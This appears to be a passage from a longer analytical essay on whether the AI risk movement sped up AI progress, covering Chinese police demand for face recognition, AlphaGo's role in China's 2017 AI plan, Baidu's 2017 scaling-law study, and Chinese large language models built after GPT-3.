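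Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that police agencies bought more face recognition in the three months after protests and other unrest in their area. Economic growth might have caused both the unrest and the spending, so they also used the weather to predict unrest, because it affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets. The result was similar. A company that won its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest released about 10 more products within two years, an increase of 48.6%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. This effect is much larger than the one in the earlier study because it includes everything a contract brings, such as money and reputation, not only the extra data.

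Both studies count products, which is a poor measure of technical progress. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of the new products were small inventions, and they warn against concluding that China's AI innovation comes mainly from political repression. The earlier study's figures support that warning, since only about 14% of the companies won any government contract, and those that won police contracts had registered an average of nine commercial products before winning their first. Some of these were established makers of surveillance equipment, such as Hikvision, so the police may have been their customers in other ways. Still, police demand seems to have enlarged an existing industry rather than created one.

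In October 2019 the US government restricted exports to SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision because of their part in surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The police wanted to identify people and prevent unrest, and the companies wanted customers and data. There is no sign that ideas about dangerous superintelligence influenced the police or the companies, or that the companies needed anything from DeepMind or OpenAI.

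### AlphaGo and the national plan

National policy is harder to separate from the risk-linked labs, because many writers trace it to AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that played Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. Go has far too many possible games for a computer to search them all, so DeepMind trained one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who would win from a given position. It trained them first on games between strong human players and then on games that the program played against itself. AlphaGo used the networks to examine only the lines of play that seemed promising. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and China's Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0 in May 2017. The version that beat Ke used residual connections, the technique from Beijing. According to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), the Chinese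 authorities blocked live coverage of his defeat.

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It set targets of 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) compares these targets with an estimate of 15 billion yuan for 2017. On that estimate, the industry would have to more than double every year until 2020, and then grow by about 20% a year for a decade.

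AlphaGo is usually described as China's "Sputnik moment", a shock like the one the Soviet satellite gave the United States in 1957. This account comes largely from two professors who had advised the government on AI and spoke to the New York Times. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, published soon after the plan, repeats their account and notes that the newspaper did not name them. Later writers made the claim stronger. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center begins the story with Xi Jinping's reaction to the Go champion's defeat, and credits a book by Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who had set up Microsoft's laboratory there. In an article for the Asia Society, Lee describes AlphaGo as a challenge and an inspiration to people in Beijing's technology district, which is evidence about entrepreneurs rather than about the State Council. The two professors were well placed to know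 what officials thought, but other people repeating their account adds little evidence for it.

Lee also points out that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie lost his last game. That is too soon for the match to have caused it, since the plan involves many ministries and covers subjects from chips to pensions, and officials finished the text on 8 July, only six weeks after the match. The government had also decided in February 2017, before the match, to make AI a national megaproject, which brings substantial funding. Lee Sedol's defeat, sixteen months before the plan, is a much more plausible cause.

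Even so, important people in China had been pushing for a national AI effort before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Ding writes that the Chinese military increased its investment in AI after the US Defense Department announced a new technology strategy in 2014. In March 2015 Robin Li of Baidu proposed a "China Brain" to the government's main advisory body. It would be a large state-backed AI project with a computing platform that companies, researchers and the military could share. In July 2015 the State Council made AI one of eleven priorities in Internet Plus, its programme for spreading internet technology through the economy.

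Four government agencies followed this up in May 2016 with a three-year AI plan that aimed for a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. The plan came two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, but it carried out a policy that was nearly a year old. The 2017 plan lists it among its foundations. Chinese AI experts writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020 dated the 2017 plan "2015–2030" (Synced, 2020).

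Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" reached their highest point of 2016 just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March, and in April military researchers held a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. But in July the government chose 15 technologies for its new megaprojects, including robotics and big data but not AI. It added AI as the sixteenth only in February 2017. AI's absence from the first list, four months after the match, suggests that AlphaGo did not alarm the leadership as much as Sputnik alarmed Washington.

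Between those two decisions, in October 2016, the White House published the first of three reports on AI. Baidu searches for AI jumped again, and Ding cites analysts who saw similarities between the reports and the Chinese plan. The plan described the major developed countries as treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and security, and did not give Go as a reason. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher, told Chinese legislators that the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia had national AI strategies, according to DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Officials may have been reluctant to credit a foreign company's Go program, so its absence from these texts isn't strong evidence that it had no influence. But the White House reports fit the timing at least as well as AlphaGo does, and they owed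 little to the AI risk movement. The first one concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

The drafters also mentioned domestic reasons such as slower economic growth, an ageing population and the need to maintain social stability. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) argues that the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and drove the plan partly to stay relevant.

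China would therefore very probably have had a national AI plan by about 2018 without AlphaGo. The match may have made the plan more ambitious and brought it forward, perhaps by several months or a year. Nobody outside the government has the drafts and minutes that would settle the question.

### AlphaGo's effect on the comparison

From March 2016, Chinese policy was no longer independent of the AI risk movement, though the link was indirect. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor, DeepMind built AlphaGo, and AlphaGo helped persuade Chinese officials that AI was important. If the plan made Chinese AI advance faster, the equation should count part of that progress as a gain from the risk-linked labs. Leaving it out would understate the acceleration.

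That part is probably small. Other companies were also working on Go, including Facebook, which had a much weaker program called Darkforest by late 2015. If DeepMind had not existed, one of them might have beaten a champion a few years later, and Chinese officials would presumably have reacted much the same way.

It is also unclear how much the plan sped up Chinese AI. Lee links it to the record investment in Chinese AI startups in 2017, when they received 48% of the world's AI venture funding. But the plan did not come out until July of that year, when investment was already growing quickly. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before, and SenseTime had announced a $410 million funding round earlier in July. Creemers and colleagues expected private companies to make China one of the leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, and doubted that a government plan would make the difference.

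State support probably mattered more for research that companies had no immediate reason to pay for. The main example is a Beijing laboratory founded with government backing in 2018, which later trained some of China's first very large language models.

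## Baidu's 2017 scaling study and why Baidu did not act on it

The acceleration claim relies most on the decision to build very large language models early. That decision became easier once researchers had shown that larger networks trained on more data improve by a predictable amount. Baidu's Silicon Valley lab showed this in December 2017, two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws, but Baidu did not build a giant language model until OpenAI had done so.

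### What the lab measured

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) measured how fast a network's errors fall as its training data grows. It covered four kinds of task: translating German into English, predicting the next word or character in English text, classifying ImageNet photographs, and recognising speech.

For each task, Baidu's researchers took one of the best existing networks and a large training set. They drew samples from the set, each about twice the size of the one before. The smallest sample often held a thousandth of the data or less. They trained many versions of the network on each sample, with different numbers of weights, and kept the version that did best on examples it had not seen. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, spread over many chips.

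When the team kept the network at one size and changed only the amount of data, the errors followed this formula:

ε(m) ≈ αm^β + γ

Here m is the number of training examples, and ε(m) is the error on new examples after training on m of them. The constant α sets the height of the curve, and β, a negative number, sets how steeply it falls. The last term, γ, is the error that remains when a network of a given size can learn no more. For example, a speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million weights at about 860 hours. When the team let the network grow with the data, they could drop γ, and the error followed αm^β. They expected the error to level off eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but their experiments never reached that point.

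| Task | β | Fall in error with 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |
| Predicting characters | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |

For images, the exponent depended on how the team measured error. It was −0.35 for a measure based on the network's probabilities, and −0.488 when the network got five guesses for each picture. Statistical theorists had predicted −0.5 or −1, so on most measures networks improved much more slowly with extra data than expected. The design of the network hardly affected the exponent. Two very different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and a better design only lowered the whole curve. The team could therefore calculate in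 advance how much more data would help, whereas a better design gave a single improvement of unknown size.

With β = −0.07, roughly the value for predicting words, ten times as much data cuts the error by 15% (10^−0.07 ≈ 0.85), and a hundred times as much cuts it by 28% (10^−0.14 ≈ 0.72).

These gains look small partly because of how researchers measure error in language models. Their measure, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) puts the loss of the best word models at 3.37, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 29 equally likely words. A 15% fall in the loss reduces the choice to about 18 words, and a 28% fall to between 11 and 12.

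The network also had to grow, though more slowly than the data. For predicting words, the best number of weights rose roughly as m^0.7, so ten times the data required about five times the weights. For images the exponent was 0.57, so the same increase in data required a little under four times the weights.

### What OpenAI added in 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) also found that, for language models, loss falls as a power of the amount of data and the network's shape matters little compared with its size. They called Hestness and colleagues' work "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". *Scaling Laws Literature Review*, a survey posted on LessWrong, dates the modern study of scaling laws from Baidu's paper.

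OpenAI's main addition was to treat computing power as a variable. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The same amount of computing power can therefore train a large model briefly or a small model for longer. Kaplan and colleagues worked out which split gives the lowest loss, so an executive could now forecast a model's loss from a computing budget. They advised that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text, which would lower the loss by 11%. They also advised ending training well before the model stopped improving.

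They also used a better network, the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in June 2017. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier word in a passage. Baidu's language tests used recurrent networks, which process one word at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier words. When Kaplan and colleagues compared the two designs, the recurrent network stopped benefiting from extra context after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformer kept improving through the whole passage of about 1,000 tokens. Baidu had therefore measured the scaling of a design that made poor use of long texts.

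Baidu and OpenAI disagreed about how much more data a larger model needs. Baidu's exponent for word-level language models implies that a model with twice the weights needs about 2.7 times the data, while OpenAI's implies 1.7 times. Their questions differed slightly, because Baidu looked for the best model for a given amount of data and did not limit computing power. OpenAI's paper was the more useful guide to spending, but its rule was partly wrong. In 2022 DeepMind found that OpenAI's advice had made models too large for their data, and that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

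Baidu's researchers also considered computing power. In another paper from the lab, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos disputed the common belief that larger models must take longer to train. Their argument is close to OpenAI's finding that larger models reach a given loss in fewer steps.

### From Baidu to OpenAI

Dario Amodei joined Baidu in November 2014, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). He had trained as a biophysicist and had never worked in machine learning. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that his job was simply to make the best speech recogniser he could, with plenty of data and GPUs. He added layers, trained for longer and used more recordings, and "saw these very consistent patterns". He thought this was beginner's luck, because an academic researcher would have been under pressure to invent something new.

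Amodei left Baidu with an informal sense of the scaling pattern rather than a scaling law. In Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, a 2024 interview, he said that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days" and thought the pattern might apply only to speech. Shortly before OpenAI's founding in 2015, he met Ilya Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general. He left Baidu for Google, moved to OpenAI in 2016, and later saw similar patterns in robotics and video games. OpenAI's first GPT model convinced him that language was the right area to apply them.

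Greg Diamos, an early member of the Baidu lab, gives a fuller account of the measurements in Connected Social Media's *Greg Diamos AI ML software pioneer*. His colleague Jesse Engel, a materials scientist by training, varied all the settings of the speech system and produced a plot in which accuracy rose smoothly with data and model size. Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers and had them spend a year trying to break the result, but they couldn't. He says Amodei understood the implications best and applied the idea to GPT-2.

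Diamos was speaking in 2024, after ChatGPT had made scaling famous, and he misdates the paper by a year. Amodei left Baidu about two years before the paper came out, so he can't have taken the finished study with him. But the two men agree that the speech work showed the pattern, and Amodei co-wrote both *Deep Speech 2* and OpenAI's scaling paper. Rewon Child, who had also worked on speech at Baidu, co-wrote the scaling paper too, so two of its ten authors had come from Baidu's lab.

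Several researchers on the 2017 study went on to build large models for American companies. Heewoo Jun joined OpenAI and worked on its next scaling paper, which extended the scaling laws to images and video. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou went to Google and helped build T5, a language model with 11 billion weights, in 2019. Mostofa Patwary went to Nvidia, where he and two former members of the Deep Speech team helped train a model with 8.3 billion weights that same year. Diamos stayed closer to hardware. According to MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, he helped found MLPerf, the standard test of computing speed for deep learning, and became a fellow at the chip company AMD.

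Baidu, which was supposed to show how AI develops without the AI risk movement, had helped to train the people who built GPT-3. This influence ran in the opposite direction from the one that usually spoils the comparison with China. However, Baidu's California lab was Chinese mainly in its ownership. Its work shows that a company with no interest in AI risk could discover scaling laws, but gives little evidence about whether researchers in China would have done so on their own.

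Amodei already had some exposure to the movement when he arrived. He told Patel that he had read some of Yudkowsky's writing by about 2005, and that AI had seemed far away until he saw AlexNet. henryaj counts him among the early effective altruists. But the experiments didn't depend on him. Engel made the first plot, Diamos's group did the systematic work, and neither man's account mentions any fear of AI.

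### Why Baidu did not build the model

The lab's purpose was to make products. Y Combinator (2017) interviewed its director, Adam Coates, and the host described the lab's goal as technology that would affect at least 100 million people. They mostly discussed turning speech into text and text into speech. Language models were a small part of this speech work. Diamos says the speech recogniser used one "basically as a spell check". A model that cost a hundred times as much would have been a better spell check, but nobody at Baidu had shown that it would be anything more.

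Andrew Ng, who had built the lab, didn't think its methods led to general intelligence. In an interview with Fortune (2015), he called talk of superintelligence overblown because nearly all useful systems learned from labelled examples, which he considered a very narrow way to learn. He thought researchers had not yet found the right ideas for learning without labels. But the lab already used a language model to correct spelling, and that model learned without labels, as Ng hoped systems would, because the text itself supplied the correct next word.

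In March 2017, nine months before the scaling paper appeared, Ng announced that he would leave Baidu. China Daily (2017) reported that Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, had become Baidu's president in January with a mandate to reshape the business, and that the company wanted to use AI to revive all its divisions. Ng called his departure amicable and said it would not slow Baidu down. Baidu then combined its research groups under Haifeng Wang, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu chief scientist Andrew Ng is stepping down*.

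Big Technology gives a less flattering account, in which people inside Baidu fought over control of the technology and interference from powerful figures in China drove researchers away until the lab fell apart. Ng declined to comment. The article dates the collapse to before OpenAI's founding in 2015, which is too early, since Diamos's group was still doing the scaling study in 2017. Even so, a lab that was losing its leader and many of its best researchers was in a poor position to ask headquarters for an unusual amount of money.

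Cost was a smaller obstacle than it seems. In their 2019 paper, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos calculated that lowering the loss for predicting words from 3.37 to 2.48, close to an old estimate of the lowest possible for English, would take 100 times the data, or 77 billion words, and a network with 23.8 billion weights. A single chip would need 84 years to go through the text once. They calculated that simplifying the network and dividing the work among 2,048 chips would reduce this to about a week.

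That comes to about 40 years of time on chips somewhat faster than those in the 2017 study, which had already used 50 years of chip time. At about $3 an hour, a typical cloud price for such a chip at the time, one pass through the text would have cost roughly $1 million. Failed runs and extra passes might have multiplied that several times. Baidu had planned to spend $60 million a year on its California site, so it could have afforded the attempt.

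The engineering was harder because the larger model would have needed thousands of chips working together to train one network, and the software for this was immature. Even the 2017 experiments often ran out of memory on a single GPU, and the longest took six weeks. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos addressed their results to hardware designers and asked them for chips with more memory. They did not propose that Baidu build the larger model.

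### Knowing that scale works and paying for it

The Baidu study gives critics of the acceleration claim a good argument. Baidu's researchers found the central regularity behind large language models while trying to improve speech recognition, and they published it for anyone to use. Within four months, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), a blog post with the same title as the paper, was explaining it to programmers. Google researchers also wanted, in early 2017, to train a model with a trillion weights on a trillion words, in work that the 2019 Baidu paper cites. Chips were getting cheaper every year, so the first large attempt would soon have been less risky.

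The best evidence that someone would have made that attempt is that Google and Nvidia were training models of around ten billion weights by late 2019. Neither company owed its existence to the movement. But OpenAI had published GPT-2 that February, so these projects don't show what the two companies would have done without GPT-2.

The opposing argument is that Baidu did nothing even though it had the evidence, the chips and a rough estimate of the cost. OpenAI later gave Amodei's GPT-3 project 50 to 60% of the company's computing power, according to Big Technology. That share is hard to justify for a better spell checker, but it makes sense to someone who believes the scaling hypothesis, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern's term for the idea that simple networks become generally intelligent if they are large enough and learn from varied enough data. A scaling law predicts only the loss, and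 Amodei himself told Patel that the loss is very predictable but particular abilities, such as arithmetic, are not. OpenAI was therefore betting on a hypothesis that neither its own measurements nor Baidu's had established.

Baidu's inaction is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because the company was reorganising, needed revenue, and had measured a type of network that was about to become obsolete. Google was stable and had transformers, but it had not invested heavily in scaling before GPT-2 either, which suggests that commercial motives alone produced caution in the late 2010s. Without OpenAI, very large language models would probably have arrived later, though more likely by a few years than by a decade.

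How much of that delay should be attributed to the movement depends on where OpenAI's confidence in scale came from. DeepMind also wanted AGI but was slow to scale up, so wanting AGI was not enough. Sutskever's confidence came from Hinton's laboratory, and Amodei's began with Baidu's speech recogniser. When Patel asked Amodei why he had drawn a broader conclusion than others, he said he didn't know and that it "may just have been random". The movement probably contributed less to their belief in scale than to the founding of OpenAI, which was willing to pay to test it.

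## Large language models in China after GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, no Chinese laboratory had announced a language model even a hundredth of its size. Within 19 months, three Chinese groups had announced models larger than GPT-3. Their papers are good evidence of how much GPT-3 influenced these projects.

### GPT-3 and the models before it

Researchers call the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token pre-training, because a second stage, fine-tuning, usually followed it. In fine-tuning, a developer trained the model further on thousands of labelled examples of one task, such as sorting product reviews into good and bad. Pre-training needs no labels, but each new task needed its own labelled examples.

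*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that a large enough model can often perform a task without fine-tuning. The user types a few examples of the task and then a new case, and the model continues the pattern with its weights unchanged. On a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% after seeing one example and 71.2% after seeing many. The last score was higher than any fine-tuned model's when that model also had to answer from memory. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

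GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which are nearly all weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. At six operations for each parameter and token (two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights), the total is:

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days.

American companies with no founding link to AI risk had been building larger models for two years before GPT-3. Google's BERT, from 2018, had about 300 million parameters and learned by filling in hidden words. Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Google's T5, both from 2019, had around ten billion, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion in February 2020. Brown and colleagues calculated that training took 6 petaFLOP/s-days for the largest BERT and 382 for the largest T5. GPT-3 took nearly ten times as much computation as the largest T5.

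OpenAI influenced T5 the least, because T5 built on Google's own work on transformers and BERT. Nvidia based Megatron-LM closely on OpenAI's GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI seven months before it announced Turing-NLG.

Baidu released its first ERNIE models in 2019. They had 12 or 24 layers, the same as Google's two versions of BERT, and Baidu improved them by changing what they had to predict during training. Many Chinese words have two or more characters, so if only the second character of "Shanghai" is hidden, the first makes it easy to predict. ERNIE's training hid whole names and phrases, which forced the model to use the rest of the sentence. This was a useful way to get more out of a small model, but GPT-3 was about 500 times the size of the larger of these ERNIE models.

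### Ding and Xiao's survey

Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, examined 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. Both are political scientists, and Ding had written the 2018 analysis of the national AI plan. They looked for the most important models, judged by parameters and computing power, and included multimodal systems that generate images or video as well as language models. They read the papers and official announcements, interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs, including some who had worked on the models, and followed discussions on WeChat and the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

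Three state-backed laboratories played a large part. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which the science ministry and the Beijing city government set up in November 2018, brought together professors from Tsinghua and Peking universities and managers from companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. Zhejiang Lab, in Hangzhou, is a joint venture of the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. Peng Cheng Lab, in Shenzhen, supplied chips for some of the largest models. Ding and Xiao see these labs as a change in how the Chinese government funds research, from mostly giving grants to individual projects to paying for computers and large teams. The new approach suits research in which a single experiment can cost millions of dollars.

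All three labs existed before GPT-3, so China had institutions that could have funded a very large model without OpenAI's example. Ding and Xiao call BAAI the most ambitious Chinese effort explicitly aimed at AGI.

The survey lists 16 of the 26 projects as trained on Nvidia chips, one of them alongside Huawei chips, and three as trained without Nvidia chips. The labs behind the other seven did not disclose their hardware. Most of the labs that did disclose it depended on an American supplier.

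The table lists the main models and the number of months from May 2020 to each one's release. The training compute figures for CPM and PLUG are Ding and Xiao's estimates. The others are calculated from the number of parameters and tokens, using the same formula as for GPT-3.

| Model | Developers | Release | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | BAAI, Tsinghua | December 2020 | 7 | 2.6 billion | 8 |
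| M6 | Alibaba, Tsinghua | March 2021 | 10 | 100 billion (mixture of experts) | unknown |
| PLUG | Alibaba | April 2021 | 11 | 27 billion | 420 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab | April 2021 | 11 | 207 billion | 600 |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI and partners | June 2021 | 13 | 1.75 trillion (mixture of experts) | unknown |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 17 | 245 billion | 3,070 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 19 | 260 billion | unknown |
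| GLM-130B | Tsinghua, Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 27 | 130 billion | 3,600 |

CPM, which Ding and Xiao call China's first large-scale pre-trained model, took about as much computing power to train as BERT had two years earlier. By the end of 2021, Inspur had used about five-sixths as much as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Several of these figures differ from the published ones. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days of training compute, which would be more than GPT-3. But it counts eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The extra two come from recalculating intermediate results that the program had discarded to save memory. This repeated work doesn't train the model any further, so the fair figure is three-quarters of the reported one. Ding and Xiao repeat the higher number. They also say that Yuan 1.0 appeared within a year of GPT-3, although their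 own table gives the correct date.

Ding and Xiao give conflicting figures for the computing used to train ERNIE 3.0 Titan. They write that training took 28 days on 2,048 Nvidia V100 chips, or about 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, but their table gives a figure equal to 486 petaFLOP/s-days. The 28 days come from *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021), in which Baidu's researchers estimated how long GPT-3 would take to train on those chips. They gave no total for their own model when describing its training, and said that it was still in training when they tested it. Titan therefore doesn't prove that Baidu had matched the computing power used to train GPT-3.

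The survey's compute figure for GLM-130B is too low because it is based on 96 Nvidia A100 chips, when the team had 96 servers with eight chips each. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports training on 400 billion tokens, which implies almost exactly the same total training compute as GPT-3.

PanGu-α's training compute is the least certain. Inspur's paper gives 796 petaFLOP/s-days, or about 600 excluding repeated computation, which implies slightly more than 40 billion tokens. The training settings listed in *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) multiply out to about 400 billion tokens, which would put the model's compute above GPT-3's, but they may describe a planned run. Ding and Xiao also say that training stopped after 40 billion tokens, and the developers called their models "still under-trained".

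### Why parameter counts mislead

In 2021 people often ranked models by their number of parameters. This works tolerably for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, if developers train them for long enough. It fails for mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router network picks one or a few of them for each token. A model with 64 experts of 10 billion parameters each that uses one expert per token has 640 billion parameters, but it does about the same amount of arithmetic per token as a dense model with 10 billion.

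Alibaba took this approach furthest. Its research arm built M6 with Tsinghua and trained it on 1.9 terabytes of images and 292 gigabytes of text. A version with a trillion parameters followed in May 2021, and one with 10 trillion in October. The larger version had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but by Ding and Xiao's figures it took less than 2% of the computing power. Alibaba trained it in 10 days on 512 chips. Its researchers began with layers that shared one set of parameters, then gave each layer its own copy and continued training. They presented this as a way to build very large models with modest resources. Junyang Lin, the first author of the M6 paper, later led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models.

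A mixture-of-experts model can perform as well as a dense one, but its parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities or to the compute used to train it. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that Google's GLaM had seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 and gave better results, yet took 2.8 times fewer chip-years to train, on newer chips.

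Wu Dao 2.0 got the most attention of any Chinese model in this period, for its 1.75 trillion parameters. BAAI announced it in June 2021 and said it had set records on nine international tests. English-language reports called it the largest language model ever trained, ten times the size of GPT-3, and said it could do everything from writing text to predicting how proteins fold. Ding and Xiao found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of separate models, including a language model, an image generator and Alibaba's M6. Its language model came in two versions, a dense one with 11 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 198 billion. BAAI never published a paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, and the comparisons with GPT-3 may have used different prompts, which can change scores considerably. The announcement was therefore very weak evidence that China had overtaken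 OpenAI.

Published results for dense models could also mislead. Zeng and colleagues tested only the versions of PanGu-α with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters on question answering and similar tasks. For the 207-billion-parameter version, which made the news, they reported how well it predicted text and gave samples of its writing. Wu and colleagues compared Yuan 1.0's training loss of 1.64 with GPT-3's 1.73, but the two models were trained on different languages and divided text into different tokens, so the losses don't show which was better. They also asked people to tell Yuan's writing from human writing, and the 83 who replied did no better than chance. However, most of those the team interviewed had picked the better text as the human one.

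### What the developers said and what they copied

The developers explained fairly openly why they started. Zeng and colleagues called GPT-3 revolutionary because it removed the need to label data and retrain a model for every task. But OpenAI had trained it mostly on English and offered it only through a restricted online service, and Zeng and colleagues wanted to promote public research on Chinese models. Sun and colleagues, at Baidu, wrote that GPT-3 had shown the "enormous potential" of larger models, and they wanted to see how ERNIE would perform when scaled up. Wu and colleagues, at Inspur, cited OpenAI's scaling laws and called GPT-3 a milestone. They complained that few researchers could afford to train a model that way, and set out to make training more efficient. Inspur sells servers, so a giant model was also a good advertisement for its machines.

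National rivalry also mattered. OpenAI did not offer its service in China, and a BAAI expert warned in an official video that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". He compared developing large models to an arms race and said that BAAI had a duty to release Chinese ones. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 only through an online service, partly to prevent misuse. This caution may have given Chinese labs another reason to build their own models, although they would have wanted a model that was good at Chinese anyway.

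None of these motives involves a fear of dangerous AI. Twelve of the 26 projects in Ding and Xiao's survey discussed ethics, mainly bias, misuse and the energy used in training. As far as their papers show, the developers had little exposure to the AI risk movement. They had extensive contact with the work of OpenAI, which the movement had helped to found.

Scientists routinely open a paper by citing famous work, so these statements alone would not prove that GPT-3 was the cause. The technical settings are stronger evidence. During training, a program called an optimiser calculates how much to change each weight, and one of its settings controls how long the size of earlier changes affects later ones. The usual value is 0.999. For GPT-3, OpenAI used 0.95, and set the strength with which weights are pulled towards zero to 0.1. PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan all used the same two values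 in their largest versions. Huawei's team had used 0.999 and 0.98 in its smaller PanGu-α models and switched to 0.95 for the largest. Titan's layers are also 12,288 units wide, the same as GPT-3's.

Large models may need settings in roughly this range, but three teams probably did not find the same values independently a year after OpenAI had published them. Zeng and colleagues also say they followed GPT-3's method for filtering out low-quality web pages. The three models are therefore not independent discoveries that scale works, which is an instance of Galton's problem that we can check.

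The copying saved money as well as thought. Ben Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3 for Rethink Priorities, a research group within effective altruism. A researcher at an industry lab told him that a developer starting from scratch might use up to ten times as much computing power on experiments as on the final model. A team that already knows the design, the settings and the likely result can skip many of those experiments.

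The teams still had difficult engineering to do. A model like GPT-3 needs 2.1 terabytes of memory during training, according to Sun and colleagues, while a V100 chip holds 32 gigabytes, so storing one copy takes at least 66 chips. Inspur trained Yuan on 2,128 chips. It put two of the model's 76 layers on each of 38 groups of eight chips, split the calculations within every layer among the eight, and ran seven copies of this arrangement on different text. Huawei's team did something similar with 2,048 of its own Ascend chips. Baidu trained Titan on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and roughly doubled its speed on the Ascend chips by dividing the layers differently. OpenAI had not released the software it used to train GPT-3, so other developers had to solve these problems themselves or adapt public tools such as Nvidia's Megatron code.

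### How early GPT-3 was

If GPT-3 prompted the Chinese models, their dates depend on when OpenAI published it. In 2022 Cottier estimated that GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than researchers should have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He combined three estimates of when a model with GPT-3's training compute would have been expected.

| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight | Contribution in months |
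|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average trend in training compute reaches GPT-3's level | June 2022 | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| The average trend reaches a tenth of GPT-3's level | July 2020 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | May 2021 | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Weighted average | April 2021 | | | 10.9 |

The interval comes from giving each estimate a margin of about 10 months either way and treating the errors as independent:

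√((0.3 × 10)² + (0.5 × 10)² + (0.2 × 10)²) ≈ 6 months

Eleven months plus or minus 6 gives an interval of 5 to 17 months. But the errors are not independent, because the first two estimates use the same data and trend line. If all three estimates were wrong in the same direction, the interval would run from 1 to 21 months. Cottier says his interval should probably be wider, and two of his three estimates, 2 months and 25 months, fall outside it.

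Each estimate has a weakness. The 25-month estimate is based on comparing GPT-3 with the average model, but GPT-3 was one of the most expensive models, and those are always ahead of the average, so Cottier gave this estimate less weight. In the second estimate, he tried to correct for this by assuming that the largest models commonly use about ten times as much computing power as the trend, a figure he chose by looking at a graph. Google's 2016 translation system had used more than 300 times as much as the trend, and by that standard GPT-3 was not early. The third estimate rests on an offhand remark by a researcher at an AI safety lab, who said that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs towards large models about a year sooner. The remark was about GPT-3's influence, and Cottier had to reinterpret it as one about when people expected such a model.

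The result depends as much on the weights as on the estimates. Moving the average trend's 30% weight to the second method reduces the result from 11 months to 4. Cottier's figure is a reasonable summary of thin evidence, but it is not a measurement.

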